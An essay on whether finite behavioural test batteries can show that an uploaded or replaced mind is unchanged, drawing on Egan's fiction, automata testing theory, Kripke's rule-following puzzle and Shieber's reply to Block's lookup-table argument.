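# Can behavioural tests show that a replaced mind is unchanged?

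## The question, and a story about a replaced brain

Mind uploading is the proposed transfer of a person's mind from a living brain to a computer or other artificial device. Nobody has done it with a human brain, and nobody knows whether it is possible. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) describes several methods. In one, technicians freeze a brain, slice it, record the neurons and connections in each layer, and load the record into a computer model. In another, tiny machines attach themselves to single neurons in a working brain. Each machine learns to simulate its neuron and replaces it once the simulation is good enough. The aim of both methods is an emulation, a computer model meant to run as a particular brain did.

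A clinic that sold such an operation would have to show that it worked, and the natural way is to test the person who comes out of it. Doctors could ask questions, set tasks and compare the responses with what the patient said and did before. A battery is a finite set of such tests, each a situation or question with a recorded response. The original is the person or brain before the operation, and the replacement is whatever takes over its work, whether a whole artificial brain or an implant in one damaged region. A hidden change is a difference between the two that the battery does not reveal. A change is hidden only from a particular battery, since a longer or finer one might expose it.

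### A test procedure in fiction

The science-fiction writer Greg Egan described such an operation in his 1990 short story *Learning to Be Me*, which is unusually explicit about the testing. Nearly everybody in the story has a small crystal computer inside the skull, officially called the Ndoli Device but known as the jewel. It receives the same sensory input as the brain but has no control over the body. Another device, the teacher, spends decades comparing the jewel's activity with the brain's and altering the jewel wherever the two differ.

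The teacher does not monitor every neuron, because that would produce too much data and damage too much tissue. It samples certain critical neurons and relies on a theorem that strictly bounds the resulting error, given some reasonable assumptions that nobody could disprove. The narrator, at sixteen, decides that the difference between human and machine must lie inside that error. His girlfriend Eva replies that denser sampling could make the error as small as anyone liked, and asks whether a jewel with half the error would be halfway to human. He drops the objection for a better one, which is that the jewel copies only whether neurons fire, while a living neuron also has a great deal of internal chemistry. Denser sampling does not help here, because the teacher would measure more neurons without measuring anything new about them.

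Most people switch in their early thirties. Surgical robots rewire the nervous system so that the jewel controls the body, and the hospital turns the teacher off. For one week, a computer compares the impulses the jewel sends to the body with those the disconnected brain is still sending. Officially, no difference ever appears. The surgeons then remove the brain and put in a spongy substitute that uses oxygen and glucose but cannot think.

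In a less formal test, the narrator's parents switch without telling him, and he notices nothing for three years. His father explains that a son who knew might have imagined some change in them. Experiments usually keep judges from knowing who received the treatment for the same reason. Asking people "Are you the jewel or the human?" would be useless. Before the switch, the correct answer is "the human", because only the brain can move the mouth, and a well-trained jewel intends to give the same answer.

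At twenty-eight, the narrator books the operation, having once fled the hospital at the last minute. Two months before the date, he decides to order some apples from an online catalogue, but his hand moves on to the next item. He cannot look away or cry out. At first he supposes that he has switched by accident, but then he realises that no switch can happen without surgery, and that he must be the jewel. His decisions had never moved the body. They had matched its movements only because the teacher kept correcting him, and the teacher has now broken down.

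During those two months, nobody who talked to the narrator could have detected the fault, since the brain still produced everything he said and did. The week of comparison could reveal it. He expects the hospital to correct him if it finds a mismatch, and he regards that correction as murder, so he resolves to imitate the brain. He fails within thirty seconds of waking in control of the body. He is drenched in sweat and cannot guess what the brain, which no longer controls the body, is trying to do. Yet nobody intervenes. His neurologist remarks that most patients are shocked to feel no different. His lover Cathy sees him shivering and blames the strain of the operation. The surgeons remove the brain on schedule.

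The narrator can only guess why he survived. Neurons die and the jewel's elements do not, so without the teacher the brain and the jewel must slowly drift apart. The designers must have chosen a week because serious divergence was rare over that period. He wonders whether they accepted a failure rate of a tenth, a hundredth or a thousandth of a per cent. With a quarter of a million people switching every day, even the lowest rate would mean two or three failures daily. A hospital that found one could restart the teacher, leaving a traumatised patient free to talk to the press and to lawyers, or it could erase the record and remove the only witness. He concludes that his hospital erased the record.

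If he is right, the comparison of nerve impulses detected the change and somebody deleted the result. Cathy and the neurologist, who had only his appearance and conversation to go on, missed the change and accepted him as the man they knew. The story also gives readers the narrator's own thoughts, which no examiner would have, so they know that the jewel has an inner life. The narrator is less sure about the brain, and in the last lines he reflects that he cannot know whether its experience was in any way comparable to his own.

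### Function, experience and identity

People who face the switch in Egan's story want to know whether they will survive it. Chalmers splits this into two questions, whether the upload will be conscious and whether it will be the same person. For both, he assumes that the upload already works as the brain did. A clinic cannot assume this, because its tests have to support it first. The clinic therefore has three questions to settle. Does the replacement think and act as the original did? Does it have experience, meaning there is something it is like to be in its mental states, as distinct from what those states cause it to do? And is it the same person?

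A person can settle the question of identity while leaving the question of experience open. In *Closer* (1992), a later story by Egan with the same device, the narrator switches at eighteen without qualms. He is not at all convinced that brain and jewel experience consciousness identically, but he has identified himself with the jewel since he was young.

Identity differs from the other two because no test of the replacement could settle it, however long it lasted. Suppose the clinic scans the brain of a person, O, and uses that one scan to run two emulations, A and B, in matched rooms. Both take the full battery and give every answer that O would have given. A and B are two beings, since the clinic could switch off A while B carried on, and they will lead different lives once they leave their rooms. If both were identical with O, they would be identical with each other, so at most one of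 them is O. Someone who is not the original can therefore produce a perfect record. The test still could not settle identity if the clinic made only A, because A's answers would be the same whether or not B existed.

Chalmers makes a related point using an upload that leaves the brain intact, so that a biological Dave and a digital Dave both exist. Most people would say that the biological one is Dave. Philosophers who think people survive uploading have several replies. Closest-continuer theories hold that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to the original, so A might be the original as long as B does not exist. Derek Parfit held that what matters is a survival relation weaker than identity, which a person could have to two successors at once. Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, compares uploading with faxing, which leaves the original sheet in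 place and prints another elsewhere. Goldwater argues that a person can be uploaded only if persons are like novels, which any copy preserves, rather than paintings, which copies do not preserve. In that case, A and B could be two instances of one person.

All of these replies depend on a theory of what persons are, and the answers in the two records are no reason to prefer one theory to another. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers that included a question about teletransportation, a process that destroys a body and builds a duplicate out of new matter. Thirty-eight per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that this is survival, and 31 per cent the view that it is death. The two groups could still agree about everything the duplicate would say or do. Anyone asking what a battery can show can therefore set identity aside and ask only whether the replacement's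 mind works as the original's did, and whether it has the same experience.

### Same answers, different procedures

Two shop assistants give change for a purchase of 13.40 from a note of 20. One subtracts and hands over 6.60. The other counts up from 13.40, laying coins and notes on the counter until she reaches 20, and hands over what she has laid down. If both are careful, they will give the same change for every price and every note. Cognitive scientists call two systems weakly equivalent when they give the same outputs for the same inputs. Strong equivalence, a term from the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, is a stricter standard. Dawson (2013), in *Mind Body World*, defines strongly equivalent systems as ones that also use the same algorithm, or step-by-step procedure, and carry it out on the same architecture, the set of basic operations from which the procedure is built. The two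 assistants are not strongly equivalent, because they use different procedures.

Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, call Pylyshyn's standard "hard" equivalence and use "strong" for a looser similarity in how two systems work through a problem, because they think his standard is too demanding for comparisons between brains and computers. That may be sensible for machines in general, but the purpose of an emulation is to reproduce the procedure of one particular brain, so Pylyshyn's sense fits it.

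Whether two systems are weakly equivalent depends on what counts as an output. If an observer times the assistants as well as checking the money, one may be slow with awkward prices and the other with large amounts of change, and they may make different mistakes. Cognitive scientists use such timings and mistakes to work out which procedure a person is following. Unlike a conversation with Cathy, the impulse-by-impulse comparison in Egan's story is one of these finer measurements.

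Passing a battery of tests does not establish even weak equivalence, which covers every possible input, including those nobody tried. Dawson recounts a 1972 test of PARRY, a program that simulated a paranoid patient and kept running values for fear, anger and mistrust. Psychiatrists interviewed PARRY and real patients by teletype. Forty practising psychiatrists then read the transcripts and did no better than chance at picking out the real patients. PARRY passed, but on a small sample of conversation, and the judges were asking only whether it resembled paranoid patients in general. Friends of a replaced person would apply a stricter standard, because they would be comparing the replacement with somebody they knew.

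A functional duplicate is a system whose parts play the same causal roles as the original's parts, whatever they are made of. Chalmers, who uses the term functional isomorph, describes an upload in which one computational element stands in for each neuron and matches its inputs and outputs perfectly. If smaller components turn out to matter, they are replaced in the same way. This amounts to weak equivalence part by part. A silicon element may work differently inside from the neuron it replaces, but the parts must influence one another in the same pattern. Chalmers says he is assuming that such duplicates are possible. If some part of a neuron's behaviour is not computable, then no program can be a functional duplicate. Egan's narrator had a simpler version of this doubt at sixteen, when he suspected that the jewel matched the firing of his neurons but left out something else that they did.

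### From recorded answers to experience

The clinic needs three inferences to conclude that a mind is unchanged because its replacement passed a battery of tests. First, it infers from the recorded answers how the replacement would answer questions that nobody asked. Second, it infers from the replacement's behaviour as a whole that the inner workings are the same. Third, it infers from the inner workings that experience is present and has not changed. Confidence in one inference does not justify confidence in the next, and if one fails, the conclusions of the others may still be true. For example, a replacement might answer some untested question differently and still have a rich inner life.

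Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, discusses an example from the philosopher Owen Flanagan in which the first two inferences both go wrong. A computer receives the numbers 1 to 5 and returns each one unchanged. The obvious guess is that it returns whatever it receives. Then it receives 6 and returns 126. The program in fact computes

(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n

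and for each of the first five inputs one of the brackets equals zero, so that only n is left. At 6 the brackets multiply to 120. The first five answers fitted both rules equally well, and nothing in them gave any warning of the sixth.

Suppose the tester now learns the output for every number. A second program, which ends with + (2n − n) instead of + n, always returns the same result as the first but takes extra steps. Flanagan was willing to accept either program as an explanation of what the computer does. Buller objects that the two explanations are incompatible, because the computer would pass through different states under each program, and that input and output alone cannot decide between them. The shorter program is not necessarily the right one, since brains may not be economical. Buller cites experiments by Sternberg in 1966 in which people memorised a short list of digits and then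 said whether a given digit had been on it. Their response times grew with the length of the list but did not depend on where the digit stood in it. Buller takes this to mean that they searched to the end of the list even after they had passed the right digit.

The step from inner workings to experience is different, because no instrument can detect experience and so check the result. Biological theorists of consciousness hold that only living tissue can be conscious, so that even a perfect functional duplicate made of silicon would have no experience. Functionalists hold that the right causal organisation is enough. Chalmers leans towards functionalism and supports it with a thought experiment about replacing a brain piece by piece. In ordinary life people attribute experience to one another without settling the dispute, although philosophers have long asked what justifies this. Egan's narrator,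 before his discovery, admits that he cannot be certain of anyone's inner life, switched or not. He still gives the unswitched more benefit of the doubt, because a jewel has spent decades learning to produce exactly the behaviour he would have to judge it by.

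## Why a finite record of answers fits many different minds

For any finite set of test questions a clinic chooses, some possible replacement would pass them all and still answer another question wrongly. Maguire, Moser and Maguire prove this in *A clarification on Turing’s test and its implications for machine intelligence*. An observer asks a sealed box a finite number of yes-or-no questions, choosing each one based on the earlier answers. She must then decide whether the box would answer every possible question correctly. If she rejects every box, she is wrong about the perfect one. If she accepts a box, there is some question she did not ask it. A second box could answer that question wrongly and otherwise answer exactly as the first does. She would ask the second box the same questions, get the same answers and accept it too.

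The proof requires only that the test leave one question unasked. It doesn't show how complicated the deceptive box would have to be, or how much testing would expose it. We can learn a good deal about both from automata theory, the mathematics of idealised machines.

### Machines with states

A pull-string light comes on at one pull and goes off at the next, although the two pulls are alike, because its response depends on its internal state as well as on the input. Saranakomana (1975), in *Experiments with Finite State Machines*, uses this example to introduce machines with a fixed, finite number of states. A table that gives the output and next state for every combination of state and input describes such a machine completely. Another of Saranakomana's machines reads a string of zeros and ones. After each digit, it prints 0 if the number of ones so far is even and 1 if it is odd. This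 machine needs two states.

| State before the digit | Next digit is 0 | Next digit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Even | prints 0, stays in Even | prints 1, moves to Odd |
| Odd | prints 1, stays in Odd | prints 0, moves to Even |

Starting from Even, the input 1011 produces the output 1101.

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a sealed box contains this machine. She tries all sixteen strings of four digits, restarting the box before each, and every output is right. The box might still contain an eight-state machine that counts the digits as well as the ones and prints only zeros from the fifth digit onwards. Vaandrager and Melse (2024) give the general argument in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* that if the longest test has N inputs, a faulty machine can behave correctly for N inputs and differently afterwards. Longer tests do not solve the problem, because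 for any length, some faulty machine goes wrong only after that many inputs.

The mathematician Edward Moore proved a theorem of this kind in 1956, in *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines*. For any machine and any finite experiment on it, other machines would have produced the same outcome, although some further experiment would tell them apart from the first. The theorem allows the experimenter to use several identical copies of the machine, so a clinic could not avoid the problem by running an emulation many times over. The theorem concerns only differences in behaviour, and a tester who knew which experiment to run could find any one of them.

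### When the test changes the state

Another theorem in Moore's paper applies even when the experimenter has the machine's complete table. In some machines, every state behaves differently from every other, yet no experiment on a single copy is sure to reveal its starting state. A box with two buttons and a lamp that flashes green or red can show why.

| State before the press | Left button | Right button |
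|---|---|---|
| A | green, moves to C | red, moves to B |
| B | green, moves to C | green, moves to A |
| C | red, moves to B | green, moves to A |

The right button distinguishes A from B, and the left button distinguishes C from both. Suppose the box is in B and the experimenter has to find this out. She presses the left button, sees green and rules out C. But that press moves the box to C from either A or B, so its later behaviour can't show which of the two it started in. If she had pressed the right button first, she would have ruled out A but lost the ability to tell B from C. Each test works only if it comes first, so she can't use both to identify B.

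The same difficulty arises when testing people. A clinic might want to know how a patient would react to news of his daughter's engagement if she told him herself, and if he read it in a letter. The clinic can observe only one of these reactions, because he can learn the news for the first time only once.

For many machines, one short experiment can reveal the starting state. *Deterministic Automata* (Calude, Calude and Khoussainov, 1996) describes a three-state machine that responds to the input aab with 0011, 0100 or 1000, depending on the state it started in. Saranakomana also notes that an experimenter with the machine's table can always find out which state it has ended in, provided that no two of its states are equivalent. For the box above, a single press of either button is enough, though the experimenter may still be unable to work out which state it started in.

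Two copies of the box in the same starting state would solve her problem, since she could press the left button on one and the right button on the other. A clinic can do this with an emulation, because a computer can start any number of runs from one saved state, but it can't do it with the original brain. The clinic could record how the emulation reacts to hearing the news in person and to reading it in a letter, but it would have only one first reaction from the patient for comparison.

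### The combination lock

Vaandrager and Melse point out that Moore also introduced machines that work like combination locks, so he must have known how quickly the number of necessary tests can grow. Suppose a device has ten digit keys and a lamp that should flash green at every press. A faulty version flashes red on the last press of one particular six-digit sequence and green otherwise. There are a million possible sequences, so a tester who has no clue to the right one and tries 1,000 different sequences, restarting the device before each, has a one in a thousand chance of finding the fault. An even chance takes 500,000 tries. At ten seconds a try, testing all million would take nearly four months of nonstop work.

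This fault requires very little machinery. The device only has to track how many correct digits have come in a row, from none to five, so six states are enough, compared with one for the normal device. A seventh digit in the combination would add one more state and raise the number of possible sequences to ten million. The lock is therefore a more serious warning than the philosopher Ned Block's imagined machine, which looks up every reply in a stored table and, as Stuart Shieber argued, would be too large to exist.

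A person could likewise respond abnormally to only one particular sequence of remarks or events. If people could choose among only twenty remarks at each turn of a conversation, there would be 64 million possible sequences of six remarks. A defect in a brain or an implant need not be like a lock, which responds to a single sequence. Many defects would affect thousands of responses, so a tester would soon find one of them. But a clean record cannot rule out a defect that only one sequence would reveal.

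### Complete tests for machines of limited size

If the tester knows an upper limit on the number of states in the box, a finite set of tests can expose every faulty machine within that limit. M. P. Vasilevskii in 1973 and Tsun Chow in 1978 independently found a way to construct such a set, which engineers call the W-method. They build the tests from the table of the machine that the box is supposed to contain.

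*Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a machine that reads strings of the letters a and b and accepts those whose second-to-last letter is a. The machine has four states, and the empty string, a, aa and ab each lead to a different one. Two checks tell the states apart: whether the machine accepts the string as it stands, and whether it accepts the string with another a on the end.

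| String so far | Accepted as it stands? | Accepted with another a? |
|---|---|---|
| none | no | no |
| a | no | yes |
| aa | yes | yes |
| ab | yes | no |

If the box gives these four different patterns, it must have at least four states. If the tester also knows that it has no more than four, she has found them all. She then adds one letter to each string and repeats the two checks to see which of the four states the box has moved to. This tests every entry in the table. Without repetitions, the full set has fourteen strings.

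There are 1,048,576 ways to fill in a table with four states, two letters and a fixed starting state, and those fourteen strings expose every one that behaves wrongly. The combination lock also had about a million possibilities, but it needed a million tests. The number of possibilities is a poor guide to the difficulty of testing because each answer from the small machine eliminates many tables, while each failed try at the lock eliminates only one combination.

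The fourteen strings are no longer enough if the box might have a fifth state. The extra state could lie one step beyond the four that the tester has found, so she has to insert another arbitrary letter before making her checks. That takes 29 strings, and allowing for a sixth state takes 59. The number roughly doubles each time because there are two letters to try at each step. Larrauri and Bloem (2022), in *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions*, state the general rule. If the intended machine has n states, there are p possible inputs and the tester allows for e extra states, the number of tests grows at most in proportion to

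n² × p^(e + 1)

so each extra state multiplies it by p. They add that the W-method is already the best possible in the worst case. The lock is such a case. The normal device has one state and ten inputs, the faulty one has five extra states, and the formula gives 10⁶, which is the million sequences that the tester had to try.

Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, applied the method by hand to several real designs. One, part of a process-control system, had five states and four input signals. It required 48 test sequences, which exposed a subtle error that two common ways of choosing tests could have missed. Another, a language of graphics commands, had seven states and eighteen inputs and required about 400 sequences. Both totals depend heavily on Chow's assumption that there were no extra states. Allowing for each extra state would multiply the number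 of sequences by the number of inputs, which is four for the first design and eighteen for the second.

| Extra states allowed | Process control (4 inputs) | Graphics commands (18 inputs) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 400 |
| 1 | 192 | 7,200 |
| 2 | 768 | 129,600 |
| 5 | 49,152 | about 756 million |

The tests cannot establish the limit on the number of states. Chow left it to human judgement, which in practice meant guessing from the design at hand. Vaandrager and Melse regard a small limit as unrealistic for a sealed box, because one more yes-or-no variable inside it can double the number of states. They instead assume that every state of the box is within a few inputs of the states reached by a chosen set of sequences. They prove that the W-method and some related methods work for all machines that meet this assumption, including those with very many extra states. This helps detect faults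 that add many states within a few inputs of those already reached. It does not help with the lock, whose last state is five digits from the start, so a tester would still have to try all million sequences to cover it.

A clinic would have trouble meeting either condition. Three hundred on/off elements have 2³⁰⁰ combined states, more than 10⁹⁰, and a human brain has tens of billions of neurons. The number of states may well have a limit, but it would be far too high to be useful. It is also not obvious that every important state of a mind can be reached from a familiar one with a few questions, since some reactions may appear only after months of living in a particular way.

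Chow's method also requires machines that have a fixed starting state and always respond in the same way to the same inputs from that state. Kocsis and colleagues extend the method to machines that can take more than one path on the same input, which relaxes the second condition, but a living brain cannot be restarted to meet the first. The tester needs a complete table of one of the two machines as well. Chow had the full table of a design that might contain errors, but only an informal description of the correct behaviour. A clinic would be in a similar position. It could have the full program of an emulation, but the correct answers would have to come from the original, who has answered only some of the questions and will answer no more if the operation destroys the brain.

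Even a battery of tests that met every condition would establish only weak equivalence. Saranakomana reduces a nine-state machine to five states by merging states that no experiment can tell apart. The two machines have different state tables, but no string of inputs, however long, will distinguish them.

### Addition and quaddition

Philosophers know the same gap as a puzzle about following rules, which Saul Kripke published in 1982 in a book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* explains it with Kripke's own figures. Someone who has never dealt with numbers above 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that this is a mistake, because the person may always have meant a different function by "plus", called quaddition or "quus". Quaddition gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise.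 If that was the person's rule, the answer should have been 5.

His past answers do not show which rule he was following. He could have correctly answered all 3,249 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 56 by following either rule. He also cannot appeal to what he had in mind about 68 + 57, because he had never thought about it.

Kripke's sceptic asks for more than a prediction of what a speaker will say. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein*, people ordinarily suppose that there are facts about what a speaker meant in the past, and that these facts determine how he ought to use the word in future. The sceptic tries to undermine that supposition. A clinic can leave this larger dispute alone, because it needs to know only whether the patient will answer 125 after the operation and whether he would have done so without it.

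The same argument works outside arithmetic. *Explaining away Kripke's Wittgenstein* gives the example of a man who says "I love Sarah" for the first time. The sceptic asks whether he had previously used "love" to mean "quove", which means to love people other than Sarah and to hate Sarah. Although this is outlandish as a claim about meaning, it describes a defect that is easy to understand. A replaced patient might feel as he always did about everyone except Sarah. If the clinic asked about his parents, his children and all his colleagues, but never mentioned Sarah, it would find nothing wrong.

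### How far simplicity helps

Kripke rejected the usual first reply to the sceptic, that addition is the simpler rule because quaddition needs a special clause for numbers from 57 upwards. Simplicity can help people choose between hypotheses about facts they cannot observe directly, but his sceptic doubts that there is any such fact in this case. That objection does not affect the clinic, because the device either has a fault or does not. The clinic may treat simplicity as evidence, but it then has to decide how good that evidence is.

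A tester can use simplicity to choose between machines that fit the same record. If she preferred the machine with the fewest states, she would choose the two-state machine over the eight-state one after the sixteen strings of four digits. Her preference would partly serve the purpose of a state limit, without ruling any machine out completely. It can mislead her, just as anyone who expected Flanagan's program to return 6 after it had returned 1 to 5 was wrong. But nobody could learn from experience without some preference of this kind, since every finite record fits endless rules that predict the next step wrongly.

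With an undisturbed person, the simple hypothesis has other support as well. Suppose a bookkeeper has added correctly for forty years. For her to start quadding tomorrow, something in her brain would have to change, and nothing has happened that would change it. Her colleagues, who learned arithmetic in much the same way and have much the same kind of brain, have gone on to larger numbers without trouble. Maguire and colleagues make a similar point about examinations. A student may happen to have memorised exactly the answers that come up, but this is unlikely if the paper is varied and nobody has seen it in advance, so a good mark is evidence of how the student would answer questions that were not on the paper. The examiner is relying on what she knows about students as well as on the marks.

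After a replacement, much of this support is missing. The replacement itself could leave an exception behind, since the scan may have missed a small group of neurons, or one component may fail under an unusual load. The bookkeeper's forty years of correct sums came from her old brain, and her colleagues are no longer a good comparison because none of them has the device.

Simplicity alone cannot make up for the loss. "The device works as the brain did" is always a shorter description than the same sentence with an exception. A clinic that preferred the shorter description would therefore accept it even if its technicians were careless or the device had failed in one in ten patients.

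Choosing the simplest device that passes the tests might favour a defective one. Suppose the person spoke Greek before the replacement, but the tests contain no Greek. The smallest machine that reproduces all the recorded answers will not speak Greek, because none of those answers requires it.

How often such devices go wrong, and in what way, matters more. Imagine that one device in a hundred contains a six-digit lock, with every combination equally likely. If a device passes a test that tries 1,000 different combinations, the chance that it contains a lock falls only from 1 per cent to 0.999 per cent. If only one device in a million had a lock, the patient could be almost certain, before answering any questions, that his own did not.

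## What random testing can show, and the rare changes it misses

Many changes to a mind would affect far more situations than a six-digit lock does. If a tester picks situations at random, she can calculate how likely she is to miss a change of a given size, even if she knows nothing about how the mind works inside. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber made such a calculation for conversation, in reply to Ned Block's argument about a machine that looks up its answers.

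### A conversation looked up in a table

In the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes a machine that would pass an hour-long Turing test but, in Block's view, would have no intelligence. Its programmers start with every string of sentences that someone could type in an hour. The number of strings is finite because typing speed is limited. The programmers keep the strings that read as conversations in which the second speaker talks sensibly. To make the replies convincing, they imagine a definite personality, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, and write what she would say.

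When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge's next remark, it keeps only the conversations that match everything typed so far, picks one of those and types the next sentence. It repeats this until the hour ends.

Block thinks this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it and put it there. He compares the machine to a two-way radio, which also gives sensible replies that come from somebody else. The difference is that the programmers finish their work before the judge asks anything. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had already remarked in 1956 that a machine with a stored response to every possible input would pass Turing's test without matching the usual idea of thinking.

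Block also lets the programmers work out Aunt Bertha's replies from a psychological or physiological theory of her. With a perfect theory, the machine could reply exactly as she would in any typed conversation of up to an hour, so no test battery of that length could expose it. The clinic could not then infer the machine's inner workings from its behaviour.

A table that covers only the questions on one battery is much smaller. Three hundred questions need three hundred stored answers, which would fit on a few sheets of paper. Shieber's reply depends on the enormous difference in size between the two tables.

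### Sampling at random

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) grants that Block's machine is logically possible, so passing the Turing test does not strictly prove intelligence. But he argues that passing can come so close to a proof that the difference does not matter in practice. He bases this argument on interactive proofs, a method from computer science in which a questioner becomes convinced of a claim by posing repeated random challenges.

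Suppose a man claims to know that two large networks of dots and lines are different, meaning that no relabelling of the dots would turn one into the other. A questioner secretly tosses a coin to choose one of them, scrambles its labels and asks him which it was. If the networks differ, he can work out the answer every time. If they are the same apart from their labels, the scrambled copy could have come from either, so he has to guess. He would then have a one in two chance of passing one round, but only about a one in a million chance of passing twenty.

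In *A Formalization of the Turing Test*, Bradford and Wollowski (1994) treated Turing's test as an interactive proof. They noted that an examiner usually has time for only a small fraction of the reasonable questions, so the test can at best give a probability.

To show what a random sample can establish, Shieber imagines a black dartboard with one red region of unknown size. If three out of four random darts land in the red, the region might still be fairly small, but if 75 out of 100 do, it almost certainly covers more than half the board. The board stands for all possible sequences of remarks, and the red region for those that a machine would answer sensibly. Shieber credits the machine with a general capacity for conversation if it would answer more than half of them sensibly, and he sets a pass mark of 75 per cent on k randomly chosen tests.

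A false pass occurs when a machine without the capacity beats the pass mark by luck. Shieber shows that the chance of this is less than

e^(−k/16)

where e is about 2.718. The 16 comes from the two percentages. If c is the share of situations that counts as a general capacity and m is the pass mark, the exponent is −k(m − c)²/2(1 − c), and with c at 0.5 and m at 0.75 this equals −k/16. Every 37 extra tests make the limit about ten times smaller.

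After 100 tests, the limit is about 1 in 500, and after 1,000 it is about 1 in 10²⁷. For 300 tests, Shieber gives 1 in 10¹⁰, as he did a year earlier in a shorter version of the argument, *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (Shieber, 2006). The correct figure is e^(−300/16), or about 1 in 140 million, and it would take about 370 tests to reach 1 in 10¹⁰. Shieber adds that if everybody on Earth took the test, one would expect no false passes at his figure. At the corrected figure, eight billion machines without the capacity could produce up to 58 false passes.

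The slip does not damage his argument, because the formula gives only an upper limit and the true chance is much smaller. A machine that responds sensibly in exactly half of all situations has about a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance of scoring 75 per cent or more on 300 tests.

### Why no table could be large enough

Sampling can expose a machine that types at random or has memorised only a few conversations, but not Block's full table, which would answer every remark sensibly. Shieber deals with the table by calculating how big it would have to be.

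A lookup table for a fixed list of tests grows in proportion to their total length, but a table for any fixed share of all possible conversations grows exponentially with the length of the conversations. Shannon estimated that English carries about one bit of information per character, so each extra character roughly doubles the number of plausible texts. There are more than 10²⁰⁰ plausible texts of 670 characters, which is about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech.

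Shieber estimates the available storage by taking the smallest region that could hold one bit to be 10⁻³⁵ metres across, which allows 10¹⁰⁵ bits in a cubic metre. The part of the universe that could have affected any given place is smaller than 10⁷⁹ cubic metres, so it could hold fewer than 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounds up to 10²⁰⁰ to be safe. A table of all conversations of 670 characters would therefore need more storage than the universe has.

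The result hardly depends on the physics. Work on quantum gravity suggests a smaller limit of about 10¹²⁰ bits, which would shorten the critical conversation to 400 characters. Even if the limit were 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the conversation would need about 4,000 characters, or less than five minutes of talk.

Block anticipated the objection that his table would be too large to build. He roughly estimated that an hour-long test would allow 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* cites a calculation by McDermott that a table for fifty exchanges would need about 10²²²⁷⁸ entries. Block replied that the machine only had to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence. He added that matter might be infinitely divisible in some part of the universe, so the whole table could fit inside a head there. Shieber answers that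 the limit from quantum gravity holds however finely matter can be divided. A clinic doesn't need to settle the conceptual dispute, because its replacement has to exist and so cannot be Block's full table.

The replacement could still be some other machine that lacks what the original had. Shieber says he has answered only Block's argument, and that a different argument against the test might succeed. Block mentions a hybrid that combines a small table with conversational tricks. He also describes a computer that predicts a person's behaviour by simulating the person's particles or neurons, which requires no giant table. He thought such a computer would imitate a person doing philosophy without doing any philosophy. The neuron simulation is close to what a clinic would call an emulation. According to Shieber, Block later said his own remarks about exact emulation had gone too far.

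### Changes that affect few situations

Shieber's test measures competence, and a mind can change a great deal and remain competent. He shows that a machine that answers 90 per cent of situations sensibly will almost never fall below the pass mark through bad luck. This tolerance suits a test of whether something can hold a conversation, since healthy people sometimes talk nonsense too. But a replacement that had gone wrong in one situation out of ten would also pass, even though the patient's family might notice the change during a single meal.

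The clinic could set a higher standard. Shieber points out that changing the two percentages only changes a constant in the exponent, but the number of tests the clinic has to give depends on that constant. If a device must be right in 98 per cent of situations and the pass mark is 99 per cent, the 16 in the formula becomes 400, and the clinic needs 25 times as many tests for the same assurance.

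The strictest rule is to reject the replacement after one wrong answer, and for that rule the exact calculation is easy. Suppose a change affects a fraction p of all situations. One random test misses it with probability 1 − p. If the tests are independent, n of them all miss it with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a change affects one situation in a thousand, the changed patient would still pass 300 random tests without a failure about three times out of four (0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74).

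| Situations affected | Missed by 100 tests | Missed by 300 tests | Missed by 1,000 tests | Missed by 3,000 tests | Tests for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 5% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 74% | 37% | 5% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 97% | 90% | 74% | 29,956 |

The numbers in the last column are about 3/p. When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is very close to e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is almost exactly 0.05, so the tester needs about 3/p tests to catch the change 95 per cent of the time. After n tests without an error, she can reject, with 95 per cent confidence, any change that affects more than 3/n of situations. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For example, 300 tests without an error rule out changes that affect more than one situation in a hundred, but not rarer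 ones.

The 95 per cent figure means that if a change of at least that size were present, fewer than one battery of tests in twenty would miss it. It is not the probability that this patient is unchanged, which also depends on how often the operation goes wrong.

A person who responds wrongly in one situation in a thousand would do so about once every ten days, or 36 times in the first year, if he met a hundred situations a day that called for a response. This counts each turn in a conversation as one situation. His wife would see a good part of the 3,000 situations he met in the first month, so she might well have better evidence than the clinic, as long as she recognised the wrong responses.

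### What a clean record predicts

Engineers who write software for aircraft and power stations have the same difficulty. Critical systems on airliners are commonly required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued that if an observer starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate and sees it run for some time without failing, she should give it only an even chance of running that long again. To give it an even chance of running for a billion hours, she would first have to see it run for a billion hours without failing, which would take about 114,000 years.

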